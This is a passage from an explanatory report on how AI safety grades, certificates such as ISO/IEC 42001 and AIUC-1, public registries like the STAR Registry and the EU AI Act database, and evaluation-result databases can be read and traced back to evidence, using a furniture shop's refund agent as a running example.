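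A company with a good policy document may also outscore one with good habits and no document. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index team. Buyers may assume that a grade covers more than it does. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its business readers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

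### Have companies changed in response?

The best evidence of an effect comes from the transparency index. During the 2024 edition, companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information earned AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha roughly half of their points. The link to the index is unusually direct because the companies released the information in reports they wrote for it.

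The 2025 edition had a similar effect on disclosures about protecting models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government they would take such precautions had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. However, the two groups of companies are different, and a company that describes a security measure for the first time may have had it for years. The index has made companies disclose more, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they build or protect their models.

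The pressure also seems to have weakened. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The Future of Life Institute's results are less encouraging about whether grading changes what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, even though the institute has graded companies twice a year. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching at the time, so the grades may have had little influence. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in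 the same edition in which the institute criticised it for backing away from its promise to pause.

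## What a certificate attests

The next document in the furniture shop's folder is a certificate, which records only that a product or company met a set of requirements. Unlike a grade, it gives no position on a scale. The buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the vendor passed easily or barely, or how hard the requirements were to meet.

### How certification works

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the general name for checking whether something meets stated requirements. The applicant first decides what to put forward, such as one product or the whole company. An assessor gathers evidence by reading documents and records, interviewing staff or running tests. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars members of the audit team from making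 that decision. Applicants that fall short usually get time to correct the faults, so a certificate may follow a poor first attempt.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from the outside bodies it authorises can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 less than four years apart.

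A supplier's own declaration is cheaper than certification, and the supplier knows the product best, but it also has a financial interest in passing its own product. A third party's certificate doesn't guarantee better evidence, because an outside auditor who only reads policies may learn less about an agent than a supplier who tests it thoroughly.

To accredit a certifier, an accreditation body examines whether it is competent and impartial, partly by watching its auditors at work. Accreditation applies only to particular standards. For example, the certification company BSI is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, Dutch and British bodies. BSI mentions all three on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page, which advertises audits for a different standard, AIUC-1. BSI words the claim correctly, but a hurried buyer could assume that the three bodies also oversee its AIUC-1 work.

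### ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to control its AI work. The organisation sets its own objectives, and the standard does not specify how well any model must perform.

The vendor could therefore aim for 80% on refund requests, score 70.5% and keep its certificate. An auditor could object to a skipped test or an ignored result, but not to the low score alone.

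A management system can still matter to the shop. The vendor will probably change its model and instructions many times during the contract, and a test of today's version can't detect faults that those changes introduce. A company that routinely retests after changes is more likely to notice them.

*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* is the standard for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. According to iTeh Standards' summary, it has rules for audit time, surveillance, recertification, suspension and withdrawal, and a template for the certificate. Accreditation bodies also use it to judge the certifiers.

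### AIUC-1: the agent

According to Fortune (2025), AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The July 2026 release, reproduced with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Not all apply to every agent, and some are optional.

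Most of the requirements concern controls, such as limits on the data an agent can reach. Six call for testing by outsiders at least every three months. These tests cover:

- attacks, including prompt injection;
- harmful replies;
- replies outside the agent's intended subjects;
- hallucinations, or invented statements;
- unsafe use of tools;
- further risks that the company has identified for its own agent.

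An outside audit firm examines the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, and its holder has to keep up the quarterly tests, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management of AI | A named AI agent and its controls |
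| Main evidence | Policies, records and interviews | An audit of controls, plus technical tests at least quarterly |
| Required performance | None set for a model | No maximum failure rate |
| Issuer | A certification body | AIUC |
| Who checks the assessor | An accreditation body, if the certifier has accreditation | AIUC |
| Usual life | Three years, with yearly audits | 12 months |

AIUC gives the example of an AI agent issuing an unauthorised refund. To prevent this, a company would restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log what it does. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a vendor could obtain the certificate even if no person approves the agent's refunds.

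This is much closer to the shop's concerns than an audit of the vendor's management. But an agent can stay within its authority and still make the wrong decision, such as refusing a refund to a customer whose sofa arrived torn. None of the six testing requirements specifically covers such ordinary mistakes, although a vendor could add them to its own list of risks.

The requirements also don't set a failure rate at which AIUC would refuse a certificate. Each company defines its own risk categories and grades their severity according to its own tolerance. It has to record the test results and follow up on problems, but two certified agents could still have very different failure rates.

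A company may be able to meet some requirements with written evidence alone. The requirements on cyberattacks and weapons, for example, are to "implement or document" safeguards. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the safety and society requirements, because some of them rest on judgement and can be met with documents alone.

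### What the public can see

AIUC publishes its requirements and their change history, but the test results for a certified agent normally go to the company that makes it. Fin describes a package containing a certificate, a badge and an audit report that includes the results. The public usually sees the badge, which companies can also display in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry.

Buyers may be able to get more by asking the vendor. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, offers its AIUC-1 and ISO certificates and reports on request, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. The furniture shop should ask its vendor for its certificates and reports too.

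Public announcements can be specific about scope without giving a result. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) named its certified agent, aIQ Capture, and reported that it had undergone more than 900 technical tests. The number of tests shows how much testing was done, but not how often the agent failed. CFO Dive describes aIQ Capture as an internal tool that interviews KPMG's staff to collect their expertise, so the certificate does not apply to the firm's other AI products. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but does not remove the risk.

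AIUC-1 itself recommends restricting access to records of adversarial tests, and it includes performance metrics among the technical details that a company might limit in public. As with model cards, the risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold the attacks than to withhold the overall failure rate, which is the figure a buyer most needs.

### IEEE CertifAIEd and a comparison of ten instruments

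IEEE, the engineering association, runs an ethics certification scheme called CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The scheme certifies people as well as products, so a vendor that advertises a CertifAIEd professional on its staff may not have had its agent assessed.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments, including CertifAIEd, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, a safety benchmark and company toolkits, but not AIUC-1. It rates each one as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions (eight according to the text, but seven in the table). CertifAIEd is rated strong on measurement, independent assurance and credibility, and partial on the rest.

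Four of the ten schemes were strong on assurance. Only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, was strong on market signalling, or giving buyers a result they can recognise and use. None was strong on impact, or whether an AI system benefits the people it affects. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that existing schemes check for harm and good procedure but don't require evidence of benefit. They propose tiered certificates whose higher tiers would require that evidence.

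The paper argues for certification, and some of its ratings are debatable. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 "none" for market signalling, although KPMG and Cursor use the certificate to reassure customers. The rating makes more sense if a signal has to convey how well a system works, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Evidence of benefit would also be hard to certify in advance. For example, an agent that saves one shop's customers a long wait may only annoy customers of a shop that already answers the phone promptly.

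### A self-certified emotion detector

The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire for judging an AI application. The assessor first describes the system and its boundaries, then rates its risk in each of six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area that needs closer study, the assessor sets objectives and criteria, gathers evidence and judges whether the measures are sufficient. Finally, the assessor checks for conflicts between areas. A developer can use the catalogue on its own product, but a pass does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

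Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied a certification catalogue to the facial emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The software did not pass because its reliability needed better documentation and more testing, and there was too little analysis of bias to certify its fairness. Its original developers no longer maintained it, so nobody could correct the faults.

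*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how the same researchers then rebuilt and improved the software. Their copy of the original picked the correct emotion from four options 53.88% of the time. Testing also found a problem which the accuracy figures did not show. The model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected if it considered all four emotions equally likely.

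The improved model had an accuracy of 68.19%, above the researchers' minimum of 60%, and they concluded that it met the requirements for reliability and fairness. The accuracy figures from before and after the improvement come from different mixtures of images, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement exactly. The researchers also count the rise in confidence to 78.7% as a gain. If that figure is an average over all the model's answers, however, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only about 68% of the time.

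The fairness result depends even more on the researchers' judgement. They accepted a gap of 3.56 percentage points between women and men, and one of up to 7.85 points between racial groups. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers allowed this because they could not find more images of older faces and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require solving this problem first.

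Autischer and colleagues also assessed only two of the six areas. Their earlier analysis had found medium risk in two more, autonomy and data protection, which they left out for lack of time. They disclose all this, but a badge reading "self-certified under the Fraunhofer catalogue" would not. The exercise did improve the software, mainly because answering the questions required the researchers to collect data and run tests that the original documentation lacked.

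### Who pays, and who gains from a pass

A third-party assessor can also have reasons to be lenient. Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC also helps applicants prepare. Schellman, the first audit firm to join the scheme, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that AIUC's team looks for gaps in an applicant's controls, helps to close them and then tests the agent. AIUC may therefore be judging the results of its own advice. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy on those systems.

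The audit firms have a simpler conflict, because the vendor chooses and pays them. SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing how service companies protect data, shows how this can affect quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire SOC 2 because it spread without a legal requirement once large buyers demanded it. But that demand also attracted auditors who compete on speed, and the Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten quality and objectivity. Audit firms do have reputations to protect, and AIUC's auditors include large firms such as BDO and Grant Thornton, according to Sensiba, another firm in AIUC's scheme.

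AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. The strength of this argument depends on AIUC's share of those losses. Suppose that passing a risky agent brings AIUC $50,000 in income and adds $200,000 to expected insurance claims. AIUC would lose $150,000 overall if it paid every claim, but would gain $30,000 if it paid only 10% of them. In this example, it has a financial reason to refuse certification only if it bears more than a quarter of the losses.

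According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission on business it brings to a partner insurer and does not carry the full risk. That weakens the founders' argument, though an insurer that lost money on certified agents could still end the partnership. The argument doesn't apply to certified companies that buy no insurance, or to harms a policy excludes.

AIUC declares its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC gained an established partner, the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. Accrediting the auditors independently, or having a separate company run the tests, would address the conflicts of interest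 more directly.

### The privacy-seal study

The economist Benjamin Edelman found that certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, he compared websites that carried privacy seals with a large set of other sites, using safety ratings from a company that tested for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

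Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe doing little to verify its applicants. A seal most helps sites that visitors have reason to doubt, so if almost anyone can get one, those sites have the strongest incentive to apply. Certified sites can then be less trustworthy than average even if the seal makes no site worse. Sites certified by BBBOnline, which had stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

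AI vendors also choose whether to apply for certification, and those with worried customers have the most to gain. But AIUC-1 includes repeated technical tests, and accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are overseen by an outside body, so both involve more checking than the TRUSTe seals Edelman studied. His result is a reason to ask how many applicants fail, but not to assume that certified agents are worse than uncertified ones. Comparing them directly would require running the same tests on both groups.

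### How to read a certificate

The shop's buyer can learn a good deal by comparing the certificate with the product on offer. In this example, the certificate is for AIUC-1 and all its details are invented:

| Item | The vendor's certificate | What the shop should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Customer service agent" | Did the assessment include the tool that pays refunds? |
| Version | 3.1 | The vendor now sells version 3.2. What changed, and did anyone retest it? |
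| Date | 10 March 2026, valid for 12 months | Is it still in force, and what did the latest quarterly tests find? |
| Requirements | AIUC-1, January 2026 release | Which optional requirements did the vendor leave out? |
| Exclusions | None listed | Did the tests include messages in Polish? |
| Assessor | An audit firm | Who ran the technical tests, and who accredited the firm? |

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, and the vendor decides which agent to submit, so buyers need to check the certificate's scope carefully. He warns that a vague description of the scope usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. The full audit report should identify the tools, model versions and data that the assessor examined.

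Changes made after an assessment can matter as much as what the assessment left out. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected parts of a system after a material change, such as a new model, different instructions, another tool or a higher transaction limit. The furniture shop would make several such changes on its first day, when it connects the agent to its own order database and enters its refund rules. A valid certificate for version 3.2 would not cover that configuration, so the shop would still need to test it before letting the agent pay out money.

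## How public registries of AI systems work

The last item in the furniture shop's folder is a link to the vendor's entry in the STAR Registry, which companies join by choice. Registries let buyers look up several vendors in one place. The EU is preparing a compulsory database for certain uses of AI, and many governments list algorithms that their own offices use. The conclusions a reader can draw from an entry, or from a missing one, depend on who has to register and whether anyone checks the information.

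### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the part of the registry for companies that build AI or use it in their services. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, an applicant starts with the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's list of security and governance controls. The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, on how its service implements those controls, and submits it online. The Alliance publishes the listing once the company meets the requirements for its level.

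| Route | What the company submits | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | The questionnaire | Software that scores the answers |
| Level 2 | The questionnaire and an outside assessment | The same software, plus an independent auditor |

The scoring software also suggests improvements, which a vendor can use to strengthen its controls or just to describe them better. If the vendor writes that its agent can't pay out more than €100 without approval, the software can score that answer, but it doesn't test the limit by requesting a payment of €150.

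A Level 2 audit can follow ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, or ISO/IEC 27001 (a standard for managing information security), or combine the two ISO standards. A company that takes the ISO/IEC 27001 route doesn't need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so two vendors at Level 2 may have had quite different audits.

The Alliance's terms can also mislead a buyer. The Alliance lists a "Level 1 certification" among what a company receives, but no third party audits the company at that level, so in ISO/IEC's terms this is only a declaration.

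The registry's one clear advantage over a badge on a vendor's website is that it publishes the documents a company submitted as well as its level and badges, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The shop's buyer can therefore read what the vendor wrote about access to customer data and ask about any vague answers.

Companies can add outside certificates, including AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, to their listings. The issuers maintain these certificates, so a buyer who wants to know whether one is still valid should ask its issuer.

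A STAR for AI entry does not normally give a test score. The questionnaire covers controls, and an AIUC-1 badge does not include a failure rate. The Alliance's two overviews give no pass mark for the automated scoring, no renewal period and no grounds for removing a listing. Buyers should at least compare the questionnaire's date with that of the version on sale.

The registry lists only companies that met the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing vendor fell short or never applied. A missing entry is a poor reason to reject a vendor that is willing to answer the same questions directly.

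### Who has to register with the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, either because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of how people use them. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include certain ones in schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. The EU database covers only systems with Annex III uses, so a medical device with a high-risk AI component can lawfully be missing from it unless its use is also in Annex III.

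Article 49 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, to register itself and the system before putting the system on the market. Organisations that use a system must register only if they are public bodies or act on behalf of one. A private school that bought an AI system to mark exams, for example, would not have to register.

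The furniture shop's refund agent is not an Annex III use, so neither the shop nor the vendor would have to register it. If the buyer searched the EU database and didn't find the agent, they would learn nothing about its quality.

The public cannot see the entries for some high-risk systems. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national databases instead. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database gives road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as examples of such infrastructure.

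### What an EU entry contains

Annex VIII of the Act sets out the fields. This table shows what they cover after the EU amended them in July 2026:

| Information | High-risk, public section | Provider judges it not high-risk, public section | High-risk, closed section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System's name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
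| Data it uses and how it works, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| Outside assessor's certificate, if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Provider's declaration that it meets the requirements | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Legal condition for not being high-risk | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
| Reasons why that condition is met | Does not apply | No longer | Does not apply |

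Public bodies that use a high-risk system add their own entry, linked to the provider's. This entry summarizes their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where one is required, on data protection. Entries in the closed section omit both summaries.

The provider enters its own data. Under *Article 71*, the European Commission runs the database and offers technical support, but neither this article nor Article 49 requires anyone to check an entry before it appears. National authorities can later demand a high-risk system's documentation and test data.

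The database will include a scanned copy of any outside certificate, giving the assessor's conclusions and any conditions. A certificate would add an independent check, but few entries are likely to have one. Only biometric systems, such as those that identify people or infer their emotions, can currently need an outside assessor among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. For the other uses, the main assurance is the provider's own declaration.

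Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must test it against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but none of the Annex VIII fields is for the test results. Readers may find some performance figures in the instructions for use, because Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. These figures are the provider's own, and readers may not learn enough about the test to judge them.

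Providers also register some tests they carry out in real-world conditions. Those entries contain a summary of the test plan and a note if the test is suspended or ended, but no results. The public can see the entries only if the provider agrees.

Providers must keep their entries up to date, although Annex VIII sets no deadline for updates. A system can stay in the database after it leaves the market, because "recalled" is one of the possible statuses, and this is useful to anyone who still has the system. Providers must give enough information to identify the system, but there is no separate field for the version, so a reader may not be able to tell whether an entry describes the current release or an earlier one.

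### Systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk

A system can have an Annex III use without being high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
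- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Suppose a company sells software that sorts applications by the job each person applied for. Recruitment is an Annex III use, but the company could argue that sorting is a narrow procedural task. If the software also ranked applicants by their personal qualities, that would be profiling, and the system would be high-risk.

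The provider makes this judgement itself, so the exception is easy to abuse. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register such systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole. Without a registry entry, a regulator might never learn that a company had exempted its own system.

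The critics won on the main point. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes the final agreement as a reversal of the earlier drafts. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it before putting it on the market. The entry has seven items:

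1. The provider's name and contact details.
2. The details of anyone who submits the entry on its behalf.
3. The details of its authorised representative, if it has one.
4. The system's name and any other reference needed to identify it.
5. The system's intended purpose.
6. The condition or conditions that the provider relies on.
7. Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

The regulation removed two other items, a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of EU countries where the system is available. In the example, the public would see that the company relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why it thinks sorting applications qualifies.

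The European Union justifies the shorter entry as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, but it seems to save providers little work. They must still write a full assessment before selling a system and give it to national authorities on request, so they could summarise their reasons in a few sentences. Removing the list of countries may also make enforcement harder, since a Polish regulator can no longer use the entries to find exempted systems on sale in Poland.

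The closed section contains even less about systems that providers have exempted. Article 49 omits the field for the legal condition for these systems, so authorities would have to request the assessment to find out why a provider considers a border-control system not to be high-risk. The article also still refers to the list of countries that the amendment deleted from Annex VIII.

### When the EU duty starts

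The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to the rules on which systems are high-risk, what those systems must achieve and what companies must do. The regulation did not change the date for the duty to register, which is in a different section of the Act.

Henning (2026) pointed out in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, a Euractiv report, that companies might still have had to register by 2 August 2026. Yet the Commission did not plan to open the database until the second half of 2027. There is a good argument that the duty to register has no effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then. The amended text does not say so directly, so a provider that wants certainty needs legal advice or a statement from the Commission.

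Even after that date, many systems already on sale will not need an entry. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one company launches a tool for monitoring warehouse staff in November 2027 and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028, only the rival has to register. For the first few years, a system may therefore be missing from the registry because of when it launched, not because its provider broke a rule.

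### Government algorithm registers

Citizens cannot choose a different tax office or police force, so they have a particular interest in knowing which algorithms public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, had counted 69 active repositories worldwide.

These figures come from *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), a study of algorithm registers in Germany. Germany has no federal register, but at least five separate initiatives have published information about AI systems. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists and applied them to the two main platforms, using only publicly available information. They marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, missing or impossible to assess from outside.

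The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), or MaKI, describes itself as a transparency register for the federal administration. Public bodies add their systems voluntarily. MaKI started in January 2025 with 46 systems in use, and by May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 more that were at various stages of planning or retirement. (A footnote in the paper puts the active share at two-thirds, but these counts make it 36%.)

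MaKI's entries cover the basics fairly well, including each system's purpose and the responsible institution. They also give a risk class, but no details of the assessment behind it. The fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed, with no explanation, so a reader can't tell whether an agency skipped the assessment, did not need one, or completed it and never uploaded the result.

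The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), had 1,305 entries and published no risk information. But it exists to help researchers and companies exchange ideas, so it is unfair to judge it as a failed government register. The same criticism is more serious for MaKI, which is presented as one.

Peljto and colleagues could not see how either platform checks its entries or how often it updates them. Both may have good internal procedures, but the public has no evidence of them. The paper's charts give every checklist item the same weight, so a missing logo counts as much as missing results from a fundamental rights assessment. This makes them a poor measure of how serious the gaps are.

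Neither platform generally publishes how agencies or companies validated their systems, let alone the test results. The Dutch national standard, a standard shared by several European cities and the German proposal all lack a field for attaching or linking to a model card. Adding one would take little work. Most citizens could read the short entry, and a specialist could follow the link to the model's tests, although the agency's system might perform differently from the tested model.

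The Netherlands has a stronger arrangement than Germany. In December 2022 it opened a single national register, with a published standard under which each entry should cover general information, responsible use and how the system works. Readers therefore know where to look and can compare agencies more easily.

Better forms have not guaranteed complete entries, though. Peljto and colleagues cite a study by Nieuwenhuizen that found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use. But she also found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, its legal basis and how they managed its risks. A register can therefore improve decisions inside an agency even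 if few outsiders read it.

A missing entry means different things in different government registers. In Germany, where registration is voluntary, an agency may use a system for years without listing it. Britain made its reporting standard mandatory for all central government departments in 2024, so a missing entry there is a better reason to ask questions.

Omissions can also follow a pattern. Researchers found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive ones such as predictive policing and welfare fraud detection. The definition of AI creates another gap. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. If a benefits office used such a method to decide whom to investigate, a register based on the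 Act's definition could omit it, and someone under investigation would then have to ask the office how it had selected them.

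## Tracing a grade or registry entry back to the evidence

The furniture shop's buyer can't judge the B+, the certificate or the registry entry without knowing which tests, if any, it is based on. Tracing any of them back to a test run takes several steps, and the attempt fails if anyone along the way left out a detail such as the model's version.

### What a working link needs

A reader needs six pieces of information to trace a published result back to the run that produced it. The examples are for the vendor's refund test.

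| Information | Example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stable identifier for the model and version | Agent 3.2, with a dated release of the underlying model | Readers apply an old score to a new version |
| The exact test and scoring rule | The 200 messages, scored by the share of trials with the right outcome | Readers compare two different measures |
| The run settings | Instructions, tools, number of attempts, harness | Nobody can repeat the run |
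| The party that ran it | The vendor | Readers mistake a first-party result for an independent one |
| A date | 3 March 2026 | Readers can't tell whether the run came before or after a change |
| A record that stays available | A log that the vendor can't quietly replace | The evidence changes or disappears |

Model names are often too imprecise to identify a model. *Evaluation Cards* cites one model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Even an exact name is not enough if a provider changes the model behind it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual test questions from the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They report that this method can detect when a provider has changed the model behind an API, the connection through which a customer's software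 uses a hosted model. Customers who suspect a change could use the method to check, but a version number in the record would be much simpler.

The name of a measure can also be ambiguous. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives two values of "perplexity" for the model Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Both values start from the same total prediction error, L, but one program calculates e^(L/number of tokens), where tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and the other calculates e^(L/number of words). This text has about 1.28 tokens per word, so the first program divides by a larger number and gets a lower perplexity. Someone who didn't know this might conclude from the two figures that one copy of the model was much worse.

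Differences in settings can be just as misleading. LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU because the testers used different harnesses. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it is not uncommon for scores from nominally identical evaluations to differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

### Every Eval Ever

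Every Eval Ever is a shared file format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on evaluating AI systems. Each record covers one test run and has up to five parts:

- **Source:** who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from a run or from a published document.
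- **Model:** its name, its developer, and the service or software that ran it.
- **Settings:** for example, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply.
- **Results:** each score with its metric, its range and whether higher is better.
- **Individual items:** an optional file of prompts, replies and marks.

The database gives every run a random identifier rather than one built from the model, benchmark and settings, because two runs that match on all the recorded settings may still differ in something nobody recorded. With separate identifiers, both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores can stay in the database, and readers can see that they conflict. But anyone who analyses the data has to find the duplicates first.

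Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. If someone finds an error, the maintainers add a correction or a retraction, so links to the original record still work. Software checks that each submission has the required fields and correct data types, but a false score in the correct format would pass.

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Many records are incomplete because contributors can leave out whatever the original source did not provide. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in for each of the 31 source formats, then averaged the rates, giving each format equal weight. On average, the model's name was present in 100% of records and a link to the source in 96%, but the temperature in only 23% and the hosting service in only 27%. The hosting service was unknown or missing for 98% of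 individual results, so the formats with the most results must omit it especially often.

Records of individual replies help explain why two scores disagree. Batzner and colleagues repeated tests of three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, the Stanford benchmark project, and compared the marks item by item. They could not compare results on a product-matching test, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows and the same HELM instructions had selected different questions. On a reasoning test, HELM's official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty replies, which scored zero, but the new run produced text and earned a few marks. The zero came from a fault in how the model was run, which a reader could not have known from the total score. Some smaller differences remained, and Batzner and colleagues note that it is not always possible to find the exact cause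 when the original record lacks details of how the model was hosted.

### How Evaluation Cards follows a score

Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, combines the run records in Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions and basic information about models, such as their size and release date. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions, called Auto-BenchmarkCards, from papers and data repositories. According to the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, each score links to a specific source document, and the project never estimates missing scores.

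To join the data, the software has to recognise different names for the same thing. It tries several methods in order:

1. It looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
2. It ignores capital letters and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match.
3. It removes a short list of known endings, such as those that mark compressed copies of a model.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to review.

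The software files "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under GPT-4o but keeps the date in a separate field, so readers can still find the exact version. Grouping compressed copies with the original model is riskier, because compression can change a model's performance.

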